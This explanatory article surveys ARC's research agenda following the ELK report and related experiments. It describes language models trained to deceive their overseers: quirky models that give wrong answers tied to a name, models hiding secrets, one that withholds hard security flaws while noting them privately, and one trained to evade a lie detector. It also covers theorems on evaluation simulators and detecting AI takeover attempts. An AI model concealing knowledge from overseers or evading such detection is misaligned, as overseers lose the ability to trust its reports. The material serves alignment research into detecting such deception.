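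ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has a short explanation that lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling with the same computation. Given time for 1/*ε*² runs of the network, the estimator's squared error should be at most *ε*² times the variance of the output. If *ε* is 0.1, for example, the estimator has time for 100 runs, and its squared error should be at most 1% of the variance. To stop the explanation from just stating the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

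The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not treat the inputs it has checked as representative of the rest. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, a simple analysis suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until it had an explanation for the run of ones. This makes sense if the network might be behaving well only on the inputs people are likely to check, though it seems perverse if the network always outputs 1.

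The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so ARC wants an algorithm to use it instead. ARC also hopes to build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. This would roughly double the total computation, which the post describes as a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. The ELK report had allowed only slightly more computation than ordinary training.

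### Estimating a network without running it

A single artificial neuron can illustrate the method. Suppose it receives two independent inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It computes 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂ and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The average output is therefore 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which can be calculated without running the neuron. An estimate from 100 random runs would typically be off by about 0.058, and one from 10,000 runs by about 0.006.

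This gets harder in a deep network, because each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, which no longer follow independent bell curves. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, passes means, variances, correlations and more complicated statistics of the same kind from layer to layer. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of layered network), Hilton (2026) reported that ARC's approach was more accurate than sampling for wide networks with random weights, both in theory and in practice. He compared the result to part of the "base case" in a proof by induction, and expected the inductive step, extending the methods to trained networks, to be much harder.

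ARC found similar methods for other random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) noted in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* that these problems have no learned parameters, so there is nothing to explain. Trained networks have been much less tractable, even when tiny. Hilton (2026) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, compared with many billions in frontier language models. The largest model that ARC thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and it had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 but failed.

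ARC had another setback in December 2026, when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a stronger conjecture that ARC had spent about six months on and was about to publish. ARC checked the counterexample with the proof-checking language Lean. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by a certain margin. The squared error of sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* after *n* runs, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, whereas ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always make the corresponding sum finite. This would have given ARC a purely formal target to give AI systems, without having to define "mechanistic".

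In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) called the work, which had taken about a person-year, a "strategic mistake". They thought they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. The counterexample does not disprove the matching sampling principle, and they became only slightly less optimistic about the agenda as a whole.

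### The 2026 contest

ARC had meanwhile started another prize contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants submitted code that reads the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron in its last layer. In 2022, ARC had judged written proposals by trying to imagine a predictor that would defeat them. This time a program ran each entry and gave it a score. As AIcrowd set out at the launch, the score for each network was:

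score = mean squared error × max(0.5, computation used ÷ computation allowed)

Lower scores are better, and using less than half the allowance earns no further bonus. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a Phase 1 entry that had an average error of 2.416 × 10⁻⁷ and a score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, so it used roughly 64% of its allowance. Its score was 4.2 times better than the sampling benchmark of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. The organisers planned to decide the prizes by rerunning each team's chosen entry on networks nobody had seen.

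Phase 1 offered $50,000 and Phase 2 another $100,000. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 and $20,000 respectively for the methods that ARC thought most improved its understanding. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* described ARC's earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". "Pedagogical" fits the ELK contest, which ARC had said was partly meant to help people understand the problem.

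Scoring by program made it harder for ARC's expectations to influence the ranking. ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling, but the leading methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of it. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers then made the networks four times wider and half as deep so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. ARC had said from the start that the set-up would probably change, and it wanted ideas for its own programme. Even so, a win for those methods in Phase 2 would be little evidence about how they perform on deeper networks, where ARC already knew they broke down.

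Entries closed on 17 October, and winners were due on 15 November. AIcrowd announced the daily entry limit for each team (50 in Phase 1 and 10 in Phase 2) but not the number of teams, so it is unclear whether the contest drew as many people as ELK had. Entry counts would be a poor comparison because one team could submit more entries in four days of Phase 1 than ARC received in total in 2022.

### Christiano's return and the place of ELK

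Christiano left ARC in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, but he kept contributing to ARC's research and co-authored the May 2026 paper on random networks. He returned as executive director in the second half of 2026, while Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in November, noted that Christiano had also recently joined OpenAI's board.

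On his return, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, make the methods work with real-world data, and answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thought it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but saw less than a 50% chance that finding them is practical. If ARC was going to fail, he thought there was a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

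His 10% estimate has a deadline and concerns a different goal from the odds in the ELK report, so it doesn't update them. In 2021 he put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at 50%, without asking whether ARC would find it in time. He still called ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan in case more conventional methods break down, and he put the chance of that happening before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%.

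Some of the strongest doubts came from inside ARC. In June 2026, ARC researcher Michael Winer wrote *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account that lists anomaly detection as an "optional" part of the plan. Winer said he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, though many colleagues were still optimistic. ARC had mostly deprioritized it. He also admitted that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of using a model's structure to produce a better estimate, and that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag".

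Winer also answers an objection that ARC had raised against some proposals in the ELK contest, which was that a reporter's workings could be cryptographically scrambled. A scrambled model would defeat ARC's estimators too, so the plan is to watch the model throughout training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

Commenters on Christiano's announcement questioned whether explanations would help with alignment even if ARC found them. One argued that alignment is a relation between a model, people's intentions and the wider world, so nothing in the model's computation can reveal which differences matter. Another asked what would ensure that a property kept its intended meaning when ARC turned an explanation into a training objective. Christiano told the second commenter that ARC was working first on phenomena with precise definitions. He said it would later have to refer to things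 like the diamond, perhaps as whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe. He had some thoughts about why this should work, but called them "far from a complete story".

He gave a similar answer about an AI that tries to seize power. ARC's methods would never show that a model was "trying" to take over, but ARC might use them to estimate the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. That estimate should rise sharply when an attempt begins, unless the takeover would leave nothing for investigators to notice. To handle that case, ARC would have to ask about the causes of people's observations as well as the observations. This is the problem of the stolen diamond and the faked picture, so ARC has postponed ELK rather than solved or renamed it.

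In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said on its home page that it was working on outperforming random sampling. The page still directed readers to the ELK report for an explanation of ARC's broader agenda and methods.

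## Experiments by others and the measured decline in direct work

While ARC was turning ELK into a question about explanations, other researchers applied the name to experiments on language models. In December 2022, within weeks of Christiano's advice that experimenters should study anomaly detection instead, Burns, Ye and colleagues published an influential early example, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They tried to extract a language model's latent knowledge from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. They thanked Christiano for discussions and cited the ELK report, but said that ARC had framed ELK as a theoretical problem about worst cases, while they treated theirs as an empirical problem that could be studied on current models.

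### Looking for truth without labels

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with yes-no questions that nobody has labelled with the right answers. The researchers write out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and record the model's activations for both versions. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the two groups no longer differ just because of the final word. Then they train a linear probe, a very simple model that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability that the statement is true. If *p*⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ the probability for the "No" version, training minimises the average of

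[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could make this term zero by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had seen most of these questions in training, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between them.

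In another test, closer to ELK, the researchers put several wrongly answered questions before the real one to see whether the model would keep giving wrong answers. This did not affect most models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The researchers did not test CCS on models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable set-up.

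### What else the probe might find

The formula does not refer to truth. On the question "Does breaking a mirror bring seven years of bad luck?", one probe might track the truth while another tracks a popular superstition.

| What the probe tracks | *p*⁺ ("Yes") | *p*⁻ ("No") | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The superstition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
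| Nothing (always undecided) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nothing (accepts every statement) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The formula rules out the last two probes but doesn't distinguish between the first two. The ELK report describes the same difficulty, in which a human simulator's answers can be as consistent as a direct translator's. A probe for any other property that only one of the two versions has would also score 0.

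The main critique of CCS along these lines was *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the problem in terms of which features stand out most. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is the wording of the answer. CCS then relies on the next most prominent difference being the model's knowledge, which it may not be.

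CCS also separates statements into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. Fabien Roger later found that some probes with random weights also did well when scored this way.

Both the method and the criticism of it attracted a lot of attention. On LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page, Burns's post on how CCS fits into an alignment plan has 244 points, slightly more than the announcement of the ELK report. Roger's critique has 166, and a discussion of the *Challenges* paper has 149.

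### Alice, Bob and EleutherAI

EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly, started a project called "Eliciting Latent Knowledge". On the project page, the group credits ARC with identifying the problem but describes its own work as building on CCS. It also describes the problem more broadly than ARC did, as the lack of any sure way to find out what a trained model believes.

The project's main experiment gave researchers models known to hold correct information while giving wrong answers, which they had previously lacked. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 12 copies of each of eight language models, one copy for each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the text and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was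 "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, the model accepts a sum when the name is "Bob" only if the sum's first digit is one too high.

The researchers then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This copies the structure of ELK, in which people can label only easy cases but need honest answers in hard ones. They measured the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. A probe trained to copy Bob scored 0.53 on the hard questions, and one trained on Alice's correct answers scored 0.87. The best probe that had seen only Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. It therefore recovered

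(0.79 − 0.53) ÷ (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

of the difference, or 75% before rounding. When the questions were no harder than those in training, the best method recovered 89%. The models had evidently kept a usable record of the right answer even where they had learned to give a wrong one.

The best method used labels. CCS, which uses no labels, recovered 54% when the researchers trained it on easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all questions. The main attraction of a method without labels is that it can learn from questions nobody can answer, but including those questions made CCS worse. All the methods were also sensitive to the set-up. Probes on later layers sometimes copied the model's wrong answers, and for one model, varying the wording of the questions cut the average recovery from 63% to 41%.

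Mallen and colleagues also tried the approach Christiano had recommended. They built an anomaly detector from Alice's easy questions alone and used it to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The best versions scored 0.95 on the same scale. This is encouraging, but the switch may be unusually easy to detect in a model trained to alternate between two behaviors based on a name.

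### Secrets and withheld answers

By 2025, the experiments had moved from models that make mistakes to models trained to conceal information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. They could recover the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. Later that year, several of the same researchers and Sam Marks, an ELK contest prizewinner, added two more kinds of secret in a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One model gave advice suited to a user of a particular sex but denied knowing the user's sex when asked.

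The researchers measured success by whether a second, smaller model could guess the secret with the help of each method. Many of the methods beat simple baselines. The most effective used only the input and output text of the model with the secret. Methods that read its internal state also helped, but less. ARC had expected the solution to ELK to depend on a model's internals, so this result shows how different the two problems are, since the right questions can bring out this kind of secret but ELK concerns facts that never reach the model's output.

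In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argued that hidden knowledge was too easy to extract from earlier test models. Extracting it from such a model may show only that the model was weak. Failing to extract it is just as uninformative if training a model to hide the knowledge also erased it.

Finke and colleagues' own test uses 500 pieces of computer code, each with one security flaw. A weaker model stands in for the human overseer and finds about 91% of the easy flaws in the test set but only 8% of the hard ones, while the stronger model finds 98% and 71%. The researchers trained the stronger model to report the easy flaws and leave out the hard ones, while still identifying the hard ones in private reasoning that the overseer can't see. The result is close to a human simulator, since the model reports roughly what its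 overseer could have found. It resisted attempts to extract the hidden answers much better than earlier test models did, but the researchers rated its resistance to further training as only partial and did not claim that it would withstand new methods.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for reading a model's concealed knowledge, and a model trained specifically to evade that method. The paper recommends using the method as one signal among several. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), from the same month, examines when probing a model is worth the effort.

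Some recent work stays closer to ARC's original idea of training an honest reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model instead of a separate reporter. Harris, Corra and colleagues keep ARC's terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). They label each training example with a description of the flawed judge who would approve of it, then ask the trained model for answers that would satisfy an unbiased judge.

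In one of their tests, a model trained on politically slanted articles was even-handed 65% of the time with this method and 50% without it, compared with 82% before the slanted training. In the other test, the method cut the rate at which a model agreed with wrong sums from 48% to 22% on average, but the habit persisted in three of the nine training runs. ARC's objection to contest entries that trained on increasingly careful judges also applies here, because in both tests the model may only have learned to imitate a slightly better judge.

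### A name with several meanings

Researchers now use "ELK" for several different problems, and some no longer trace it to ARC.

Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, studied how a video model represents whether a bowling ball hits the pins, and introduced ELK as a field, citing Burns and colleagues. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, wrongly credited Mallen and colleagues with formally introducing the problem in 2023 and proposing CCS as a method for it. ARC had named the problem two years earlier, and CCS came from Burns and colleagues.

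| Work | What ELK means there | Source credited |
|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Finding patterns in a network's activations that reliably track the truth | ARC |
| Chereddy | Much the same | Burns and colleagues |
| Park and colleagues | Recovering hidden beliefs from activations | Mallen and colleagues |
| *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) | Designing a training strategy for a capable AI that honestly reports its beliefs | ARC |
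| Harris and colleagues | Extracting what a model knows when its outputs give incomplete information | ARC |
| Finke and colleagues | Extracting information from a misaligned model that knows more than its overseer | ARC |

Only the impossibility paper keeps ARC's emphasis on a training strategy. Most of the others treat ELK as something done to a model after it has been trained.

In *MechELK*, Park and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 84.7% and a 6.2-point improvement over CCS. The six results in their main table actually average 83.4%, which is 9.4 points better than CCS. More seriously, their procedure uses the correct answer to each question to decide which parts of the model to examine, whereas ELK is about questions for which nobody has the correct answer.

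### Why success would not meet the worst-case standard

These experiments test whether a method works on particular existing models. Under ARC's rules, one consistent description of a model on which the method fails is enough to defeat it. If the builder proposes training a linear probe on Alice's easy questions, the breaker can describe the predictor that ARC used against some contest entries. That predictor lists facts in the order it derived them, so no fixed weighted sum would always find the diamond's location. This counterexample defeats the proposal even though none of the 96 quirky models worked that way.

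The experiments are also limited because researchers have to know the answers themselves to mark a probe right or wrong. Mallen and colleagues said they could not practically test questions that human experts can't answer, because they would have nothing to check the results against. But when people know all the answers, a probe that has learned what a well-informed person would believe gets the same score as one that has learned the truth. The experiments with quirky models show that a probe can avoid copying the model's output, but not that it can avoid copying human beliefs.

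Finke and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using a weaker model as the overseer. The researchers know both the truth and what the overseer would believe, so they can check which one a method recovers. However, the hidden facts are still things like memory leaks, which programmers already have words for. None of these experiments includes the severe ontology mismatch that was the ELK report's main concern.

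Experiments on current models can still be useful because they can estimate how independent a probe's mistakes are from a person's, which the builder-breaker game can't do. Mallen and colleagues argued that a probe can help even if it is no more accurate than a person, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a person misses 10% of a model's false answers and so does a probe. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If they always miss the same ones, as they would if the probe were a human simulator, 10% get past both.

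### Counting the posts

LessWrong's ELK page, which listed 109 dated posts in mid-June 2026, gives a rough measure of how interest changed. The table counts these posts by year, in total and for two smaller groups. One group, proposals and counterexamples, contains posts whose titles mention ELK and describe a proposal, submission, idea or counterexample, excluding ARC's contest announcement. The other, posts about CCS, contains those whose titles include the method's name or the phrase "Discovering Latent Knowledge".

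| Year | All ELK posts | Proposals and counterexamples | About CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from 14 December) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 56 | 9 | 4 |
| 2023 | 20 | 0 | 7 |
| 2024 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 (to mid-June) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The number of posts fell by almost two thirds between 2022 and 2023, and has stayed between about 10 and 15 a year since. Of the 56 posts from 2022, 24 appeared between January and March, when ARC was running the contest and publishing its results. Proposals then stopped. The last title that fits the rule is *A rough idea for solving ELK*, from 8 September 2022, which has two points. That was more than two months before Christiano advised experimenters to work on something else, so his advice can't have caused this part of the decline, and the end of the prizes is a more likely cause.

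The counting rule is crude. It misses John Maxwell's proposal about hypothetical sensors, whose title uses none of the chosen words, but includes someone else's summary of Abram Demski's proposal. It also excludes the three posts from 2025 in which Matolcsi looks for obstacles in the plan that grew out of ELK, much as a breaker would. The page is also unreliable because it depends on someone tagging each post. It leaves out Soares's critique from July 2022 but includes an unpopular post about decision theory.

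Most direct work never became a post. ARC received 197 proposals in early 2022, but only five titles from February and March fit the rule. A zero in the table therefore means that people stopped publishing proposals under that name, though some may have continued in private. Even so, it is hard to explain by tagging why the count fell from nine to zero and stayed there for more than three years.

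Academic papers would be a useful comparison, but there is no reliable yearly count of those citing the ELK report. The report is a Google document, and researchers disagree on its date. Mallen and colleagues cite it as a work of 2021, while Burns and colleagues and Finke and colleagues cite it as one of 2022. A citation search would also miss papers like *MechELK* that credit the problem to someone else. At least six papers from February to October 2026 discuss ELK by name, and four of them credit ARC. These examples aren't enough to tell whether such papers are becoming more common, but they show that experiments under the name continued long after forum proposals had stopped.

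### The forecasting question

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who wrote two of the 2022 posts, asked people to bet on the problem's future. Manifold's *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026* is a question on a forecasting site where people trade with play money. Gao would answer "No" if any of three things happened:

- Someone solved worst-case ELK in a way that was fairly easy to use.
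- Someone showed conclusively that ELK would be easy in practice, or unnecessary, up to at least superhuman AI.
- Researchers identified a much simpler part of ELK as the crux for alignment and moved their efforts to it.

Gao would still answer "Yes" if ELK became part of a more general problem, or if it looked easy in some current models but there was no strong reason to expect it to be easy in much more powerful ones. One commenter asked whether mechanistic anomaly detection could count as the simpler part. Another asked what would happen if nobody had solved ELK but Gao no longer thought it important. In that case Gao would answer "No", but only on strong evidence, and would defer heavily to people who still considered ELK a crux.

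Manifold showed a 74% chance of "Yes" in both July and December 2025. It is not clear how Gao resolved the question after the deadline, but "Yes" looks likelier under the question's written rules. Nobody had found a worst-case solution, and the experiments fit Gao's description of success on current models that might not carry over to stronger ones. The best argument for "No" is that ARC moved to explanations and estimation, but ARC never presented these as a much simpler problem.

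The question is about whether people still need a solution to ELK, and they could need one even if hardly anyone were looking for it. A second question on Manifold, about whether ELK research would produce an important result by the same date, came closer to measuring progress. Jacob Pfau, a doctoral student who was building a benchmark for ELK, was to decide the answer, and he said that beating existing methods on the benchmark would very likely not be enough for a "Yes". The market probability of a "Yes" was 66% in September 2024 and 31% in October 2025. Apparently only about a dozen people had traded on it, so the whole fall could be due to a few of them changing their minds.

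## Arguments that the problem cannot be solved

Some readers doubted from the start that ELK had a solution. The early comments about the problem's decidability and MIRI's scepticism included no arguments. Other people supplied several arguments over the following months, and in June 2026 a paper offered a proof.

### Arguments from 2022

The pseudonymous LessWrong user throwaway8238 entered the contest in January 2022 with a much smaller version of the SmartVault. It contains only two facts: whether something that looks like a diamond is visible, and whether it is a fake. The AI knows both facts, but people can see only the first. They want it to answer "yes" if the visible diamond is real and "no" if it is fake. The two cases look the same to them, so they have to label both the same way, and the AI can't learn from training to answer them differently. The entrant concluded that "the problem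 as stated is unsolvable".

ARC's short reply did not address this argument, so the entrant posted it on LessWrong and asked what was wrong with it. One reader answered that the simplification had removed what might make ELK solvable. Real situations range from simple ones that people can follow to complex ones that they can't, so a method might learn from the simple ones and extrapolate, but the simplified version's two true-or-false facts gave it nothing to extrapolate from. Another reader at first took the post for a failed solution, but eventually realized they agreed with the entrant that ELK needs some extra assumption. The reader had thought this so obvious that they took the whole point of the contest to be finding an interesting assumption.

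The entrant, throwaway8238, assumed that nobody knows the AI's inner workings. ARC's version of the problem is easier, because the reporter reads the predictor's internal state. But designers can have this access without knowing in advance how the state is organised, and the worst-case standard lets the breaker choose the organisation. The entrant thought that designers had to commit to defending against a particular kind of AI. To the question of whether people could elicit latent knowledge from an arbitrary AI, the entrant answered "No", but for an AI built with a known technique on known hardware, the answer was "Possibly, tell me more."

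Another reader sent ARC an argument from the philosophy of language. Instead of "safe", an AI might learn the concept "shmafe", meaning safe from every attack that people could understand or detect. No training example distinguishes the two. The reader argued that the AI's meaning could differ from a person's whether a word gets its meaning from a definition, an original act of naming, or the speaker's intentions. The reader admitted that this comes close to proving that no two agents can ever communicate, which is a good reason to distrust the argument. The reader meant it to apply only to things like justice, or harms too subtle for people to grasp, and thought ELK was possible for facts that people could understand and some sensor could verify.

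Abram Demski, one of the contest's winners, raised a more technical difficulty. ARC wanted a method that works even when direct translation takes an arbitrarily large amount of computation. Taken literally, this requirement makes ELK intractable, because no practical method can do that much computation. Demski hoped to avoid the problem by defining knowledge more narrowly, so that a predictor could, for instance, know how a row of dominoes is arranged without knowing how they will fall.

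One of his definitions counts a fact as known if some program can read it from a record of the predictor's computation and

*K* + log *T* < *L*

where *K* is the program's length, *T* is its running time and *L* is a chosen limit. Suppose *L* is 2,000 and logarithms are to base 2. A program of 1,000 bits that runs for 2³⁰ steps scores 1,030, so the predictor knows whatever it reads. If the fact is encrypted with a 5,000-bit key, a program has to either contain the key or search for it, and scores around 5,000 both ways. The predictor then doesn't know the fact, and an honest reporter needn't report it. Demski pointed out that even if a translation is easy to run, it may still be intractable to find.

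Christiano replied that ARC had not meant the translation to be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. If knowledge is what a predictor uses to make good forecasts, he saw some hope that a reporter needs to be no more complex than the predictor, with an allowance for the human's model of the world. A later post on the Alignment Forum argued that this limit holds only for a narrow version of ELK. Christiano said he knew of no case that seemed impossible and would want to refine the problem statement if someone found one. He also thought that impossibility arguments very often relied on unclear cases, where it was debatable whether the model knew the answer.

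### A formal definition of honesty

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026) avoids such debates by defining what an AI believes. It represents the AI's situation as a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with decision and utility nodes added. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, a decision node stands for the AI's answer, and a utility node stands for its score. Arrows into the decision node show what the AI observes before it answers. The developers can observe some nodes, and the rest are latent for them.

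A training strategy consists of an objective, a procedure for collecting data and an algorithm that turns an initial agent into a trained one. The objective can depend only on nodes that the developers observe. They can't directly reward correct answers about a latent fact, because they don't know the fact. They also can't directly reward the AI for saying what it believes, because its beliefs are usually latent too. A strategy solves ELK if it produces a capable agent that answers honestly about latent facts.

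A second diagram represents the world as the AI believes it to be. An answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if, for every other possible answer *ŷ*,

*P*ᴬ(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ *P*ᴬ(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations)

where *P*ᴬ is the probability according to the AI's own diagram. In the paper's weather example, an agent gives sunshine a probability of 0.6 and rain and fog 0.2 each. Its honest answer is "The sun is shining", and this is still honest if it turns out to be raining. The definition suits language models, which mostly assert facts instead of listing probabilities, but it lets an honest agent leave out a 40% chance that it is wrong. The owner of a vault would want to know about that.

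An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it matches what the agent believes. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report is honest but not truthful. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the difference disappears for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. Rewarding true answers therefore also rewards honesty when the developers can check the answers, but the difficulty remains for questions they can't check.

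### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the developers work in a windowless building and judge the weather from a camera on the roof. The agent receives the camera footage and satellite data. The camera works throughout training, but later someone tapes a photograph of a blue sky over the lens. The example is invented, but the argument follows the paper's proof.

The proof compares two scoring rules. One gives a point for the answer most likely to be true given the agent's information. The other gives a point for agreeing with the evaluator, here a developer watching the footage.

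| Situation on a rainy day | Evaluator's best guess | Agent's answer | Score for truth | Score for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, camera working | Rain | "Rain" | 1 | 1 |
| Training, camera working | Rain | "Sunshine" | 0 | 0 |
| Later, photograph over the lens | Sunshine | "Rain" | 1 | 0 |
| Later, photograph over the lens | Sunshine | "Sunshine" | 0 | 1 |

The two rules always give the same score in training, so an agent that pursues agreement does as well as one that pursues truth. Once the photograph is in place, the best answer under one rule is the worst under the other. The paper calls the agent that pursues agreement an evaluation simulator, which generalizes ARC's human simulator to any kind of evaluator.

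The last step depends on how the training strategy chooses between agents. A strategy is "indifferent" between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it might produce either. The theorem states that if a strategy is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training, and the evaluator is always right in training but wrong in some other situation, the strategy may still produce the evaluation simulator.

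The developers could try adding the photograph to the training data, but a companion theorem reaches a worse conclusion for this case. If the evaluator's mistakes are predictable, every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest. For example, if the photograph is up in a tenth of the training cases, all on rainy days, and fools the evaluator each time, the honest agent scores 0.9 on average and the evaluation simulator scores 1. Random mistakes do less harm. If the evaluator misreads one rainy day in ten for no discernible reason, "rain" is still the answer most likely to match the evaluator's, so the honest answer is still the best one to give.

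The ELK report had already made the main point of both theorems informally, and the paper states the conditions exactly. Given those conditions, the proof is short. A strategy that doesn't distinguish between honest and dishonest agents can't guarantee an honest one, so assuming indifference comes close to assuming the conclusion.

### Which strategies escape the theorem

The theorem does not cover objectives that depend on a model's internal structure. The paper models an agent only as a rule for how it answers in each set of circumstances, without describing the computation behind the answers. The abstract limits the result to strategies that depend "only on agent behaviour", and the paper suggests that future work could use interpretability methods to provide feedback.

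ARC had expected much the same limit in January 2022, when it steered contest entrants towards penalties on a model's internal structure. The ELK report's penalties were meant to make training select one of two reporters that give the same answers in training. If such a penalty worked, the strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply to it. ARC had found counterexamples to each penalty, but these don't prove that every possible penalty fails.

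The theorem might also not rule out some strategies that look only at behaviour. ARC thought the most plausible surprise would be an objective that is computationally hard to game, probably because the AI itself helps calculate the score. Training would then favour honesty because the dishonest alternative would be too hard to compute. Ordinary training methods may also inherently favour some solutions, such as simpler ones. The abstract's wording is therefore broader than the theorem, which requires indifference as well as feedback based on behaviour.

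A builder could also reject the assumption that the evaluator makes mistakes on some cases outside training. With enough help from AI assistants, people might be able to check every answer that matters. The ELK report assumed that this help would reach its limit while the predictor still knew more than people did, but nobody has shown that this pessimistic assumption holds for real systems.

The paper assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out ontology mismatch. This makes the builder's task easier than in ARC's version, and the theorem still holds, so rejecting the assumption would not help the builder. Without shared variables, it might not even be clear what an honest answer is, since the question may be about something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

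A month later, Jansma (2026) argued in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe of a language model's activations can fully capture truth. Jansma drew on the logician Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently expressive language can't define its own truth. However well its designers train it, a probe will misclassify a sentence such as "The probe classifies this sentence as false." The sentence is false if the probe classifies it as true, and true if the probe classifies it as false.

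Jansma's argument rules out a probe that is right about every sentence, but solving ELK doesn't require one. ARC asked only for answers to straightforward questions, and "Is the diamond in the room?" does not refer to the reporter's own verdict. A reporter could fail on every sentence like Jansma's and still correctly report whether the diamond is in the room.

### Three meanings of "unsolvable"

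People who call ELK unsolvable may mean that nobody can guarantee an honest reporter, that nobody knows how to train one, or that every method will fail in practice. The evidence differs greatly between these claims.

The June 2026 theorem supports the claim about guarantees, for strategies that meet its conditions. The result matters for the problem as ARC posed it, because the worst-case standard also rejects a method over a single possible failure. A similar proof that covered penalties on internal structure would show that worst-case ELK has no solution. Nobody has produced one, so the question Christiano and Xu gave odds on is still open.

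Nobody knows a strategy that meets the worst-case standard, and the amount of computation required isn't the only reason. A reader asked ARC for any method that solved ELK, however impractical, hoping to work backwards from it to a practical one. An ARC researcher replied that, if losing capabilities is acceptable, you can train a model to predict what people would predict with help from AI assistants. But this limits the AI to what people can find out with that help. The researcher knew of no method that kept an AI's superhuman abilities and had slowness as its only drawback, and guessed that finding one would be most of the way to a full solution.

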